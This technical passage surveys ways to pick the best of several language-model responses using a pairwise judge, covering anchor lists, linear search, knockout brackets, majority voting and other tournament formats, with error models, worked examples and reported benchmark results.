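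The anchors change during training to keep up with the model. A response that falls outside the current range can become the new lowest or highest anchor. When three or more responses land between two anchors, the middle one joins the list. Anchors that no longer have responses next to them eventually drop out, except the lowest and highest. The average list grew from four anchors to about 7.5, and the original Nectar responses moved towards the bottom.

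The evidence for updating the anchors is mixed. When the first anchors came from Nectar, freezing them after the first pass through the training prompts lowered the average from 57.3 to 55.0. When the first anchors came from the model being trained, freezing them raised the average from 55.3 to 56.5. Starting with more anchors didn't reliably help. Four anchors did better than two or seven with Nectar responses, but seven did best with the model's own responses.

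This method needs ordered anchors for each prompt. Training uses the same prompts several times, so the computation spent ordering the anchors is spread over several uses. A new prompt from a user has no anchors. The system could generate some responses and rank them, but that ranking would already identify the best one. For a prompt that occurs only once, it is simpler to take the references from the list itself.

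## Linear search with a current best response

When every response faces the same reference, a badly chosen reference can decide the winner. Linear search changes the opponent as it goes, because any response that beats the current best takes its place. Wang and colleagues use this method for GRAM when they want only the best response and not a ranking, and so do Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *GRAM-R²*. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, give pseudocode for it, which they run on a shuffled list:

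1. Put the responses in random order and make the first one the current best.
2. Show the judge the current best and the next response on the list, the challenger.
3. If the judge prefers the challenger, make it the current best.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the list runs out, then return the current best.

Their version makes one call per comparison and always shows the current best response first. In *LLM-Blender*, Jiang, Ren and Lin (2023) used an earlier form, which they called a single bubble sort run. It combines the judge's scores from both presentation orders.

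Suppose the shuffled list for the circle problem is D, B, A, E, C, where only B and E have the right answer.

| Comparison | Current best | Challenger | The judge prefers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | D | B | B |
| 2 | B | A | B |
| 3 | B | E | E |
| 4 | E | C | E |

The system returns E, which is correct. If the judge had wrongly preferred A in the second comparison, the search would have discarded B, but E could still have beaten A. A mistake in the last comparison would have been worse, because no correct response would have been left to beat C.

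Linear search takes n − 1 comparisons, the same number as scoring against one reference, or twice as many calls if each pair is compared in both orders. However, it needs n − 1 rounds instead of one. Both GRAM papers suggest divide-and-conquer for running comparisons in parallel.

One pass can do nearly as well as comparing every pair. Jiang and colleagues had a judge choose among machine-written summaries of news articles and measured ROUGE-1, the word overlap with a human summary. The summarising model's default output scored 44.56, the linear search's choice 47.29, and the choice based on all pairs 47.39. Choosing a summary that is almost as good as the best one lowers the average score very little, but choosing the wrong response matters more on a mathematics problem with one right answer.

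### When only one response is best

Two simple models show how often the search goes wrong. Both assume that the judge's errors in different comparisons are independent. *Robust Value Maximization in Challenge the Champ Tournaments with Probabilistic Outcomes* (Bhaskar, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2026) makes the same assumption about sports tournaments with this format.

In the single-best model, one response is better than all the others, and the judge prefers it to any rival with probability p. If it stands first on the list, it has to win all n − 1 comparisons. If it stands at position i, with i ≥ 2, it misses the comparisons before its arrival and has to win n − i + 1. The search therefore returns it with probability

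p^(n − 1) at position 1, and p^(n − i + 1) at position i ≥ 2.

For eight responses and p = 0.9, position makes a large difference:

| Position of the best response | 1 or 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comparisons it has to win | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Chance that the search returns it | 47.8% | 53.1% | 59.0% | 65.6% | 72.9% | 81.0% | 90.0% |

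The average over all positions is 64.7%. Shuffling the list doesn't raise this average, but it keeps a fixed order, such as one language model's responses always coming first, from favouring the same responses every time. Bhaskar, Chaudhary and Dey (2025) also note in *Maximizing Value in Challenge the Champ Tournaments* that a late challenger has better odds because stronger players may already have been eliminated.

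If a scorer that uses less compute has already roughly ranked the responses, the search should start with the lowest-ranked one and compare the highest-ranked one last. *Large Language Models are Effective Text Rankers with Pairwise Ranking Prompting* (2023) does this with search results. Each pass starts at the bottom of an initial ranking and carries the preferred document upwards.

The average falls quickly as the list grows. With 64 responses it is 14%, about nine times the chance of picking the best response at random. The average also depends heavily on p, and 0.9 is optimistic for difficult material. The 8-billion-parameter GRAM-R² model of Wang and colleagues picked the better response in 81.0% of the pairs in JudgeBench, a test of judges on varied tasks, but in 61.9% of the coding pairs. With eight responses, p = 0.8 gives an average of 42% and p = 0.62 gives 20%.

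The single-best model is harsh because it counts the second-best response as a failure and makes every rival equally hard to beat. Jiang and colleagues found that their judge was more accurate when two candidates were further apart in rank, so a real search will lose the best response mostly to rivals ranked close to it.

### When several responses are correct

The right-or-wrong model suits problems like the circle problem better. Each response is correct with probability c, independently of the others. The judge picks a correct response over an incorrect one with probability p. When both are correct or both are incorrect, its choice doesn't matter.

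Let q be the chance that the current best is correct. After the next comparison, the current best is correct in either of two cases:

- Both responses were correct, which has probability qc.
- Exactly one was correct, which has probability q(1 − c) + (1 − q)c, and the judge preferred it.

The new chance is therefore

q′ = qc + p[q(1 − c) + (1 − q)c].

The search starts with q = c. If c = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the formula becomes q′ = 0.5q + 0.45, and q is 0.5 after the first response, 0.7 after the second, 0.8 after the third and 0.85 after the fourth. After eight responses, it is 0.897.

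It never passes 0.9, however long the list. To find this ceiling, set q′ equal to q and solve:

q* = pc / (1 − c − p + 2pc).

Accuracy reaches a ceiling because each new response can replace a correct current best as well as an incorrect one. With c = 0.5 and p = 0.9, an incorrect challenger replaces a correct current best in 5% of comparisons, because half the challengers are incorrect and each wins 10% of the time. A correct challenger replaces an incorrect current best in 45%. When the current best is correct with probability q = 0.9, the two kinds of replacement cancel out (0.9 × 0.05 = 0.1 × 0.45), and more responses no longer raise accuracy on average.

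The denominator also equals pc + (1 − p)(1 − c), which makes the ceiling an instance of Bayes' rule. It is the chance that a response is correct after it has passed one test that is right with probability p. A judge with 90% accuracy can therefore leave the search far below the oracle when correct responses are rare:

| Share of responses that are correct | Accuracy with 8 responses, p = 0.9 | Ceiling, p = 0.9 | Ceiling, p = 0.8 |
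| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 63.2% | 69.2% | 50.0% |
| 50% | 89.7% | 90.0% | 80.0% |
| 80% | 97.3% | 97.3% | 94.1% |

In the top row, doubling the list from eight to sixteen responses raises the search's accuracy only from 63.2% to 68.7%, while the oracle's rises from 83% to 97%.

If p is below 0.5, the ceiling is lower than c and every extra response makes the result worse. This may explain what Srivastava and colleagues found when they used linear search on WildGuardTest, a set of prompts that includes harmful requests. With a standard pairwise judge, the share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer rose from 32.8% with two responses to 42.1% with 32. With their own judge, trained to ignore superficial features, it rose from 32.2% to 39.4%. On some of these prompts, the judges probably chose compliance over refusal more than half the time.

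In both models, the judge errs independently in each comparison. If a wrong response has a persuasive style that fools the judge every time, it will beat all later responses, and its position on the list will matter much less.

### Starting early and stopping early

Linear search can start as soon as two responses exist, and it needs to store only the current best and the challenger. If the language model writes its responses one after another, and a comparison takes less time than writing a response, the user waits for only one comparison after the last response arrives. If all eight responses arrive together, the user waits for all seven comparisons.

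Starting the search before all the responses are finished can conflict with shuffling them. When a language model writes eight responses in parallel, the short ones finish first, so a search that takes responses as they finish gives the long ones the advantage of a late position. Responses sampled one after another for the same prompt are already in random order and don't need shuffling.

Linear search also suits human judges, who can read one new response at a time instead of a whole list. *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (2025) uses it to learn a user's taste, repeatedly asking the user to choose between the current best response and another one.

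When responses have fixed scores, a system can stop searching once it finds one that scores high enough. Comparisons provide no such score, but a run of wins is evidence that a response is good. In the right-or-wrong model with c = 0.5 and p = 0.9, suppose the judge chooses at random between two correct or two incorrect responses. The first response on the list then has a 50% chance of being correct before any comparison, 70% after one win, 84% after two and 93% after three.

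The last figure is above the 90% ceiling because the ceiling is an average over all final winners, including those that only just became the current best. At the end of a long search, a response that has just replaced the current best is correct only 79% of the time. A system could therefore stop after the current best wins three times in a row, or generate another response if the current best is new. Three straight wins are weaker evidence if the judge repeats its mistakes, since a persuasive wrong response can also achieve them.

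### Protecting the current best

If the current best always appears first, position bias helps or harms it in every comparison. Suppose a judge prefers the best response 95% of the time when it appears second but only 80% when it appears first. In the single-best model with eight responses, the search returns the best response 50% of the time on average if the current best always appears first, and 69% if it always appears second. An unbiased judge with the same overall accuracy, 87.5%, would give 58%. Bias towards the current best is useful because later responses are less likely to displace it by mistake.

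A developer who knows the direction of the bias can therefore gain accuracy without extra calls, but the direction varies between judges. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) notes that judges most often favour the first response. *BayesJudge* (2026) found the opposite in Claude Haiku 4.5. Among 908 pairs of summaries where the order affected its verdict, the model chose the second summary both times in 794 pairs and the first both times in one.

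The size of the bias also varies between judges. Across the 21 judges in *Reliability without Validity* (2026), the first response's share of wins differed from 50% by between 0.2 percentage points (Gemini 2.5 Pro) and 19.2 (Qwen 3 8B). A judge with a small gap can still change its verdicts when the order is swapped, because changes in opposite directions can cancel out. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, swapping the order changed four judges' verdicts on 24 to 53% of pairs of summaries. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), eight judges evaluating responses that contain advertising gave inconsistent verdicts 31.4% of the time on average, and the most consistent judge did so 24.4% of the time.

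A safer rule is to compare each pair in both orders and replace the current best only if the challenger wins both times. *WARP* (2026) treats inconsistent verdicts as ties, and in a linear search a tie can leave the current best in place. If each call is right 90% of the time, independently of the other, an incorrect challenger displaces a correct current best in 1% of their comparisons instead of 10%. A correct challenger displaces an incorrect current best in 81% instead of 90%. With c = 0.5 and eight responses, accuracy rises from 89.7% to 97.6%. In the single-best model, the average rises from 65% to 80%.

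Settling disagreements by coin toss would remove the position bias but would not produce this gain, because the chance of a right decision would be p² + p(1 − p) = p.

The rule also changes which positions are favourable. The best response is now selected 93% of the time when it is placed first, 76% when second and 81% when last. Shuffling is still necessary, and a response already expected to win should now go first instead of last.

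These gains are upper estimates, because both calls compare the same responses and often make the same errors. If response A's confident style misleads the judge, A may well win in both orders. The rule needs up to twice as many calls. The system can skip the second call whenever the challenger loses the first, but the remaining comparisons then take an extra round.

*Exploration with Limited Memory* (Assadi and Wang, 2020) takes the protection further for items that arrive one by one. Its algorithm stores one item, the "king", with a budget that grows with each arrival and shrinks with each test. Each challenger faces the king in a series of contests. The king stays if it wins any of them, and is replaced only when its budget runs out. If comparisons are right two times in three, the algorithm finds the best item with high probability, using a number of comparisons proportional to n. This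 avoids the ceiling, but only if repeated comparisons of the same pair have independent errors. If a language-model judge made the same mistake each time, repeated comparisons would use up the budget without correcting the mistake.

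## Knockout brackets and divide-and-conquer

Linear search is slow because each comparison has to wait for the winner of the previous one. A knockout bracket avoids most of this waiting by comparing separate pairs of responses at the same time:

1. Shuffle the responses and pair them off.
2. Run the judge on all the pairs at once and drop the losers.
3. Pair off the winners and repeat until one response is left.

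For the circle problem, where B, E and G have the right answer, a bracket might go like this:

| Round | Comparisons | Winners |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A–B, C–D, E–F, G–H | B, C, E, G |
| 2 | B–C, E–G | B, E |
| 3 | B–E | E |

The system returns E after seven comparisons in three rounds. Linear search also takes seven comparisons, but in seven rounds.

Divide-and-conquer splits the list in half, finds the best of each half in the same way, and compares the two winners. The eight responses split into A–D and E–H, and then into the pairs A–B, C–D, E–F and G–H. The judge starts with these pairs, so it makes the same seven comparisons as in the table. Divide-and-conquer with halves is therefore a knockout bracket. It differs from one only if the splitting stops earlier, for example at groups of eight that the system then searches linearly.

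Some brackets re-pair the winners at random after every round. If the system shuffled the list at the start, re-pairing doesn't change any response's chance of winning, but it can add waiting time. A judge that writes out its reasoning takes longer on some pairs than others. In a fixed bracket, a comparison can start as soon as its two responses are known, but with random re-pairing, the next round can't start until the slowest comparison in the current one finishes.

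### Rounds, byes and limits on simultaneous calls

Each comparison removes one response, so a bracket of n responses takes n − 1 comparisons. Each round removes about half of the remaining responses, so the bracket takes log₂ n rounds, rounded up.

If n isn't a power of two, at least one response gets a bye, meaning it advances without a comparison. With six responses, the system can compare two pairs in the first round and give the other two responses byes, which leaves four. It can also compare all six in pairs and give one of the three winners a bye in the second round. Both versions take five comparisons in three rounds.

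A bye raises a response's chance of winning. If the best response beats any rival 90% of the time, it wins the bracket of six 81% of the time with a bye and 73% without one. Byes should therefore go to random responses, but code that splits an unshuffled list in halves always gives the byes to the same positions.

A bracket saves more rounds over linear search as the number of responses grows. For 64 responses, linear search takes 63 rounds and a bracket takes six. A mixed scheme divides the responses into eight groups of eight, searches all the groups linearly at the same time, and puts the eight winners in a bracket. This takes ten rounds, seven for the groups and three for the bracket. All three schemes make 63 comparisons.

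The figure of six rounds assumes that 32 comparisons can run at once. A lower limit stretches the early rounds:

| Comparisons that can run at once | Linear search | Groups of eight, then a bracket | Bracket |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 63 rounds | 63 rounds | 63 rounds |
| 4 | 63 | 17 | 17 |
| 8 | 63 | 10 | 10 |
| 16 | 63 | 10 | 7 |
| 32 | 63 | 10 | 6 |

If the system can run at most eight comparisons at once, the bracket is no faster than the mixed scheme. Running eight at once requires capacity for 16 simultaneous calls if each comparison is made in both presentation orders.

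### Why a bracket can also be more accurate

Wang and colleagues suggest divide-and-conquer because it is efficient and can run in parallel. The main texts of their two GRAM papers don't compare its accuracy with that of linear search, but the bracket is more accurate under both error models from the discussion of linear search.

In the single-best model, the best response has to win log₂ n comparisons in a knockout bracket, each with probability p, so a bracket of eight returns it with probability p³. For p = 0.9, this is 72.9%, compared with an average of 64.7% for linear search, where the best response has to win 4.4 comparisons on average. Linear search is better only if the system can place the best response near the end of the list, where its chance of being returned is up to 90%.

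In the right-or-wrong model, let r be the chance that a response still in the bracket is correct, which starts at c. The winner of its next comparison is correct if both responses were correct, or if exactly one was and the judge, with probability p, picked it:

r′ = r² + 2pr(1 − r).

With c = 0.5 and p = 0.9, r rises from 0.5 to 0.70 after one round, 0.868 after two and 0.960 after three, which requires eight responses. Linear search through the same eight responses reaches 0.897, and adding more responses cannot raise it above 0.9.

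The bracket has no such ceiling. Writing e for the chance of a wrong winner, 1 − r, turns the formula into

e′ = 2(1 − p)e + (2p − 1)e².

When e is small, each round multiplies it by about 2(1 − p), which is below 1 for any p above one half. Accuracy therefore tends to 100% as the list grows. In linear search, a correct current best can still lose to a challenger that hasn't won any comparisons. In a bracket, both responses have won the same number of comparisons, so a correct response's late opponents are usually correct too, and either choice by the judge is then right.

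The difference is greatest for long lists, as these figures for 64 responses and p = 0.9 show:

| Scheme | Returns the single best response | Returns a correct response, c = 0.5 | Returns a correct response, c = 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear search | 14% | 90.0% | 69.2% |
| Groups of eight, then a bracket | 47% | 99.9% | 98.4% |
| Bracket | 53% | over 99.9% | 99.1% |

With a weaker judge, accuracy rises slowly as the bracket grows. For p = 0.6 and c = 0.5, a bracket returns a correct response 65% of the time with eight responses and 77% with 64. If p is below one half, each round makes a correct winner less likely. For p = 0.4 and the same c, a bracket of eight returns a correct response 35% of the time, compared with 40% for linear search.

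These comparisons also assume that in linear search a challenger needs only one win to replace the current best. If it must win in both orders, linear search reaches 97.6% accuracy with eight responses, c = 0.5 and p = 0.9, compared with 96.0% for the bracket, but takes up to twice as many calls. A bracket has no current best, so this rule doesn't apply to it, but it can make a third call when the first two disagree. If the calls err independently, this raises p from 0.9 to 0.972 and the bracket's accuracy to 98.9%.

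### When errors repeat or accuracy varies

The bracket's advantage depends on the judge's errors being independent across comparisons and on p being the same for every pair of correct and incorrect responses. A bracket never repeats a pair, but errors can still be correlated because the judge can wrongly prefer the same incorrect response to every correct one it faces.

Suppose that 50% of responses are correct, 45% are plainly wrong, and 5% are wrong but so persuasive that the judge prefers them to anything else. The judge never prefers a plainly wrong response to a correct one. As in the earlier example, it picks the correct response in 90% of the pairs that contain one correct and one wrong response, but now the outcome depends only on which kinds of response are on the list. Linear search and a bracket both return a correct response if the list contains at least one and no persuasive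 wrong ones, which has probability 0.95^n − 0.45^n.

| Number of responses | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 64 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bracket, independent errors | 70% | 87% | 96% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| Either scheme, persuasive wrong responses | 70% | 77% | 66% | 44% | 4% |

Two judges with the same accuracy on pairs can therefore give opposite results on long lists. In the second row, the list soon becomes long enough to contain a persuasive wrong response, and neither scheme can remove it. Changing the search order doesn't fix this over-optimisation.

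Accuracy that varies between pairs can cause a slower decline. *Provable Scaling Laws for the Test-Time Compute of Large Language Models* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which 20% of responses are correct, 20% share one wrong answer and 60% share another. The judge picks the correct response over the common wrong answer 90% of the time but over the rarer one 40% of the time. It has no preference between the two wrong answers.

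A bracket does well here at first because it removes the common wrong answer. It returns a correct response 50% of the time with eight responses and 63% of the time with 64. With longer lists, the rarer wrong answer meets the correct one more and more often, and accuracy falls towards zero. Linear search levels off at 44%, but the bracket is more accurate at any practical list length.

### What tournament theory proves

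Mathematicians have compared knockout formats for sports in which the better player doesn't always win. *Random Knockout Tournaments* (Adler, Cao and colleagues, 2016) considers formats that fix the number of matches in each round and draw the players at random from those not yet eliminated. Player i has strength v_i and beats player j with probability v_i / (v_i + v_j), which is the Bradley–Terry model in another notation.

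If one player is stronger than the rest and the rest are equal, the strongest player provably has the best chance of winning in the balanced format. In this format, the first round reduces the number of players to a power of two, and everyone still in plays in each later round. The strongest player's chance is provably lowest when each round has only one match. Both results are only conjectures when the rivals differ in strength.

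The format with one match per round differs from linear search because it draws both players afresh for each match, so the previous winner may sit out. With eight players and p = 0.9, the strongest player wins this format 70.1% of the time. With linear search, the strongest player wins 64.7% of the time, less often than in the worst format the theorem covers. This is possible because the theorem doesn't cover linear search. According to Adler and colleagues, Willi Maurer proved in 1975 that, again with one stronger player and equal rivals, balanced structures are best among fixed structures with randomly placed players, which include linear search.

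Another of their theorems applies to rivals of unequal strength. A player's chance of winning the tournament is at most what it would be if every rival were of average difficulty, because harder rivals are more likely to survive into the later rounds. If the best of eight responses beats its rivals 90% of the time on average, but some are harder to beat than others, its chance of winning all three rounds is at most 72.9%.

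Where the byes go matters little. With six players of strengths 6, 4, 3, 1, 1 and 1, the strongest wins 44.22% of the time if the byes come in the first round, and 44.12% if all six play in the first round and the bye comes in the second.

### Repeating comparisons to guarantee a good winner

A system can also repeat each comparison and take a majority vote. Falahatgar, Pichapati and colleagues (2017), in *Maximum Selection and Ranking under Noisy Comparisons*, show how to spread the repeats over a bracket. Their algorithm, KNOCKOUT, doesn't need the same p for every pair. It assumes that the items have a true order and puts two conditions on an item's advantage, which is the amount by which its chance of winning exceeds one half. If A is better than B and B is better than C, A's advantage over C must be at least as large as the larger of A's advantage over B and B's advantage over C, and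 no larger than their sum. The Bradley–Terry model meets both conditions, but a judge with cyclic preferences doesn't.

With probability at least 1 − δ, KNOCKOUT returns an item that the best one would beat with probability no higher than ½ + ε. The number of comparisons it needs is

O((n / ε²) log(1/δ)).

The O means the number grows no faster than this expression, apart from a constant factor. Repeating every comparison equally often would add a factor that grows with the number of rounds. KNOCKOUT avoids this by using fewer repeats in early rounds, when there are many pairs, and more in later rounds, when there are few. The repeats per pair rise by a factor of about 1.6 or a little more each round, but the number of pairs halves, so each round adds less to the total than the one before.

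Falahatgar and colleagues infer from a lower bound proved by Uriel Feige and colleagues in 1994 that no algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Feige and colleagues assume that, in any pair of items, one has at least a minimum advantage over the other. Their method would never finish if two items were equally good, whereas KNOCKOUT can return either one. If the probabilities don't have to fit any order, finding the best item takes a number of comparisons proportional to n².

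The bound's constant factor is large. For eight responses with ε and δ both set to 0.1, KNOCKOUT may repeat each first-round comparison up to about 4,300 times, though it stops early when one response is clearly ahead. The bound shows how the number of comparisons grows with the number of responses, but it isn't useful for deciding how many comparisons to budget for a language-model judge.

Chen and colleagues prove similar results for language models. Their system writes n responses, compares each pair in the bracket K times and takes a majority vote. They assume that the model writes a correct response with probability at least c, which must be above zero. They also assume that each comparison picks the correct response with probability at least p, which must be above one half for every possible pair of a correct and an incorrect response. Then

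P(failure) ≤ (1 − c)^n + ⌈log₂ n⌉ · e^(−2K(p − 0.5)²).

The first term is the chance that the list contains no correct response. The second comes from following the path of any one correct response up the bracket. The final winner is correct if the vote favors the correct response whenever a correct and an incorrect response meet on that path. The path has at most ⌈log₂ n⌉ comparisons, and the exponential bounds the chance of a wrong vote in each.

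For n = 8, c = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the formula gives an upper bound on the failure rate of 12.6% with 10 votes per comparison and 0.9% with 20. With a single vote, the bound is above 1 and guarantees nothing, although the exact failure rate in the right-or-wrong model is only 4%.

A second theorem shows that the failure rate still tends to zero as n grows when the number of votes K is fixed, even at one. The proof uses the formula for r′ above as a lower bound. The theorem's simpler formula for the required n is also conservative. For c = 0.2 and p = 0.9, it gives 2,048 responses for a failure rate of 1%, while applying the formula for r′ round by round shows that 64 are enough.

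Repeated votes help only if the judge's errors change from one call to the next. *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul, 2018), a survey of learning from paired comparisons, states this assumption by treating each outcome as independent of all earlier ones.

Language-model judges often break the independence assumption. Chen and colleagues ran their comparisons with little randomness, and accuracy with a single model barely changed once K reached two. Two calls were enough to show the pair in both orders, and further calls mostly repeated the same verdicts. When two models shared the judging, four calls were enough to cover both models and both orders.

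The main test used GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. With Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B sharing the work, accuracy rose from 45% with one response to 55% with 64. A bracket of eight responses did better than a vote among 64, and took at most 40 model calls instead of 64, including the calls that wrote the responses. The theorem's limit of 100% applies only to questions that meet its assumptions. On questions where the judge had seemed to be right more than half the time, accuracy in fresh runs rose from 55% to 80% and then levelled off.

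The same system can continue as more responses arrive. It runs a bracket of four, then another bracket of four new responses, and compares the two winners, which is equivalent to a bracket of eight. The next batch should contain eight responses and the one after that 16. If every batch has four, the scheme becomes a linear search among batch winners and again has a ceiling, which is 98.3% for c = 0.5 and p = 0.9.

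### Brackets with trained judges

*Aligning Large Language Models by On-Policy Self-Judgment* (2024) describes an early use of knockout tournaments for language models, with a model judging its own responses. The responses are the leaves of a tree, and the winner of each comparison moves up a level. The paper uses this design because the number of calls grows in proportion to n, the number of responses, whereas comparing all pairs requires a number of calls that grows with n². It credits the tournament idea to work from 2023.

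*PairJudge RM* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) adapts the knockout rules to mathematics problems. Its judge reasons about two solutions and marks each as correct or incorrect. If it marks only one as correct, that one advances. If it marks both as correct, one advances at random, and if it marks both as incorrect, both are eliminated. The tournament groups solutions by final answer and never compares two from the same group.

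For the circle problem, the first round might pair A with B, C with E, F with D, and G with H. Suppose the judge marks only B correct in the first pair, both C and E in the second, neither F nor D in the third, and only G in the fourth. If C wins the random draw against E, B, C and G remain. In the second round, B beats C and G has a bye. B and G both give 56, so the tournament can stop after five comparisons in two rounds.

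Byes go mostly to solutions from the largest team, because they are the most likely to lack an opponent with a different answer. This favours common answers, much as a vote would. Dropping both solutions when the judge rejects them can leave nothing to return, and the published pseudocode has no rule for that case.

Liu and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Flash run 343,000 tournaments to produce training data for the judge, a 7-billion-parameter model. Gemini marked both solutions correctly in about 1.3 million of 2.2 million comparisons, and they trained the judge on a filtered set of 432,000 of these. The table gives the judge's average accuracy over three language models and lists of 16, 32 and 64 solutions.

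| Selector | MATH-500 | Olympiad Bench |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best pointwise reward model on each test | 66.3% | 30.0% |
| Vote on the final answer | 69.4% | 32.8% |
| PairJudge RM with a bracket | 73.0% | 33.9% |

The bracket beat the vote in 16 of the 18 combinations of test, language model and list length. With Llama 3.1 8B on MATH-500, the bracket's accuracy rose from 61.0% with 16 solutions to 65.6% with 64, while the vote's rose from 57.0% to 58.8%.

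These results don't show how much of the gain comes from the bracket, since the judge, its training data and the team rule all differ from those used in the alternatives. The paper also doesn't test linear search with the same judge. A separate test supports judging solutions in pairs. With the same training budget, a judge that read two solutions marked 67.3% correctly on average, compared with 62.3% for a judge that read one.

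The *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) uses a plain bracket with random pairs and no ties. Its models have 7 and 32 billion parameters and were trained by reinforcement learning on about 420,000 pairs. The reward was +1 for choosing the better response and −1 otherwise, so the models learned to reason without examples to copy.

In one test, the bracket chose among eight solutions to each problem in MATH, a competition mathematics dataset. The paper compares the bracket with process reward models, which score a solution step by step.

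| Selector | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Vote on the final answer | 86.8% |
| Process reward model, 7B | 87.8% |
| Process reward model, 72B | 88.5% |
| Bracket, 7B judge, one call per comparison | 88.2% |
| Bracket, 7B judge, eight calls per comparison | 88.7% |
| Bracket, 32B judge, one call per comparison | 90.0% |
| Bracket, 32B judge, eight calls per comparison | 90.4% |
| Oracle | 91.7% |

Accuracy rose from round to round, as the right-or-wrong model predicts for a judge that is right more than half the time. When the paper compares its models with the process reward models, it uses their results with eight calls per comparison, or 56 calls per problem instead of seven. With one call per comparison, the 7B judge falls slightly below the 72B process reward model. The 32B judge stays ahead and comes within 1.7 points of the oracle, so a better search order could add very little on this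 test.

Harder questions and longer lists leave more room for improvement. With 32 responses per question, the 32B judge's bracket averaged 77.4% across MATH and two broader academic question sets, MMLU-Pro and GPQA. Taking five votes per comparison raised the average to 79.7% but required 155 calls per question instead of 31. A pointwise scorer with 27 billion parameters averaged 55.8% on the same responses. The two systems differ in much more than their search procedure, and most of the gap probably comes from the judge's ability to reason.

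A bracket can also stop early to produce a shortlist. *From What to Why* (2025), on choosing conditions for chemical reactions, cuts 5,000 candidates to 50 by pairing them at random and having a panel of language-model agents vote on each pair. This takes 4,950 comparisons over seven rounds. The last round has to be partial, because a full one would cut the remaining 79 candidates to 40. If the panel makes no mistakes, the best candidate will survive, but only about 30 of the 50 best will be kept, because strong candidates will eliminate each other when they are paired.

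## Using more comparisons for a safer winner or a full ranking

A knockout bracket of eight drops four responses after a single comparison each, so one mistake by the judge can eliminate the best response. Extra comparisons make this less likely and can also rank the other seven responses, which a bracket leaves mostly unordered.

### Repeating each comparison

The simplest safeguard is to run every comparison three times and let the majority decide. If each vote is right with probability p, independently of the others, the majority is right with probability

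p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

In the single-best model, one response beats any rival with probability p. If p = 0.9 and the majority of three independent votes decides each pair, that response wins each match with probability 0.972. A bracket of eight then returns it 91.8% of the time (0.972³), up from 72.9% with one vote per pair. This takes 21 comparisons instead of seven but still only three rounds, because the three votes on a pair can run at the same time. Skipping the third vote when the first two agree lowers the average to about 17 comparisons but adds rounds.

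It is best to add extra votes in the late rounds, which have the fewest comparisons, as the KNOCKOUT algorithm does. Taking three votes in the final alone raises the best response's chance of winning to 78.7%, with nine comparisons in total. Taking three in each semi-final as well raises it to 85.0%, with 13 comparisons.

Voting helps little when the judge is weak. With p = 0.6, a majority of three votes is right 64.8% of the time, and the best response's chance of winning the bracket rises only from 21.6% to 27.2%.

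### Double elimination, Swiss pairing and round-robin

Double elimination drops a response only after its second loss. A response that loses in the main bracket moves to a second bracket, and the winners of the two brackets meet in a final. If the unbeaten response loses the final, the two meet again, because each has now lost once. With eight responses, seven must lose twice, which takes 14 comparisons, or 15 if the final is replayed. With p = 0.9, the best response wins 88.7% of the time. In 16.5% of tournaments, it wins after losing in the main bracket.

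Double elimination needs fewer comparisons than taking three votes on every match in a bracket, but it takes six or seven rounds. It also works better when the judge always makes the same mistake about a pair of responses. Repeating that comparison would give the same result, but the second bracket matches the loser with other opponents. The loser may still meet the original opponent again in the final.

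Swiss pairing eliminates no responses. Each round pairs responses with equal or nearly equal numbers of wins. Eight responses need three rounds of four comparisons, or 12 in total. The number of undefeated responses halves each round, leaving one after the third. That response has won three comparisons, just like the winner of a knockout bracket, so it is no more likely to be the best. The five extra comparisons are all between responses that have already lost, so they affect only the lower places. Swiss pairing therefore needs more than three rounds to choose the best response more reliably than a bracket does.

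A round-robin compares all 28 pairs in one round and returns the response with the most wins. If the seven rivals are equally good and ties are broken at random, the best response wins about 86% of the time for p = 0.9. That is slightly less than with double elimination, because 21 of the 28 comparisons don't involve the best response and can give a lucky rival many wins.

| Scheme for eight responses | Comparisons | Rounds | Returns the single best response, p = 0.9 |
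| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bracket | 7 | 3 | 72.9% |
| Swiss pairing, three rounds | 12 | 3 | 72.9% |
| Bracket, three votes from the semi-finals on | 13 | 3 | 85.0% |
| Double elimination | 14 or 15 | 6 or 7 | 88.7% |
| Bracket, three votes throughout | 21 | 3 | 91.8% |
| Round-robin | 28 | 1 | 86% |

These figures assume independent errors, which favours repeated votes more than the other schemes.

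### How the formats compare in practice

Guan and Du tested the four formats with a panel of judges instead of one. In their method, Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments, five language-model judges compare the same two responses, each on a different aspect. For mathematics, the aspects are unit handling, overall clarity, calculation mistakes, domain knowledge and edge cases. A judge can state no preference. The response with more votes advances, and a random draw settles ties. In the paper's circle problem, four judges preferred the solution that gives 56, and the units judge had no preference.

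The judges need no training, so a user can change the criteria for winning the tournament by writing another prompt. When Guan and Du added a judge for conciseness and counted its vote three times, the chosen solutions to problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, became 13 to 16% shorter. The number of correct answers fell by at most three in any of their mathematics tests.

The most complete test of formats used 300 chess problems. In each problem, GPT-5.2 read the moves of a game and had to complete the last move with a legal destination square. It wrote eight responses to each problem, and GPT-5-mini judged them.

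| Format | Correct on all problems | Correct when the list contained a correct response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single elimination | 70.00% | 87.5% |
| Swiss pairing | 70.33% | 87.9% |
| Double elimination | 72.33% | 90.4% |
| Round-robin | 75.67% | 94.6% |
| Oracle | 80.00% | 100% |

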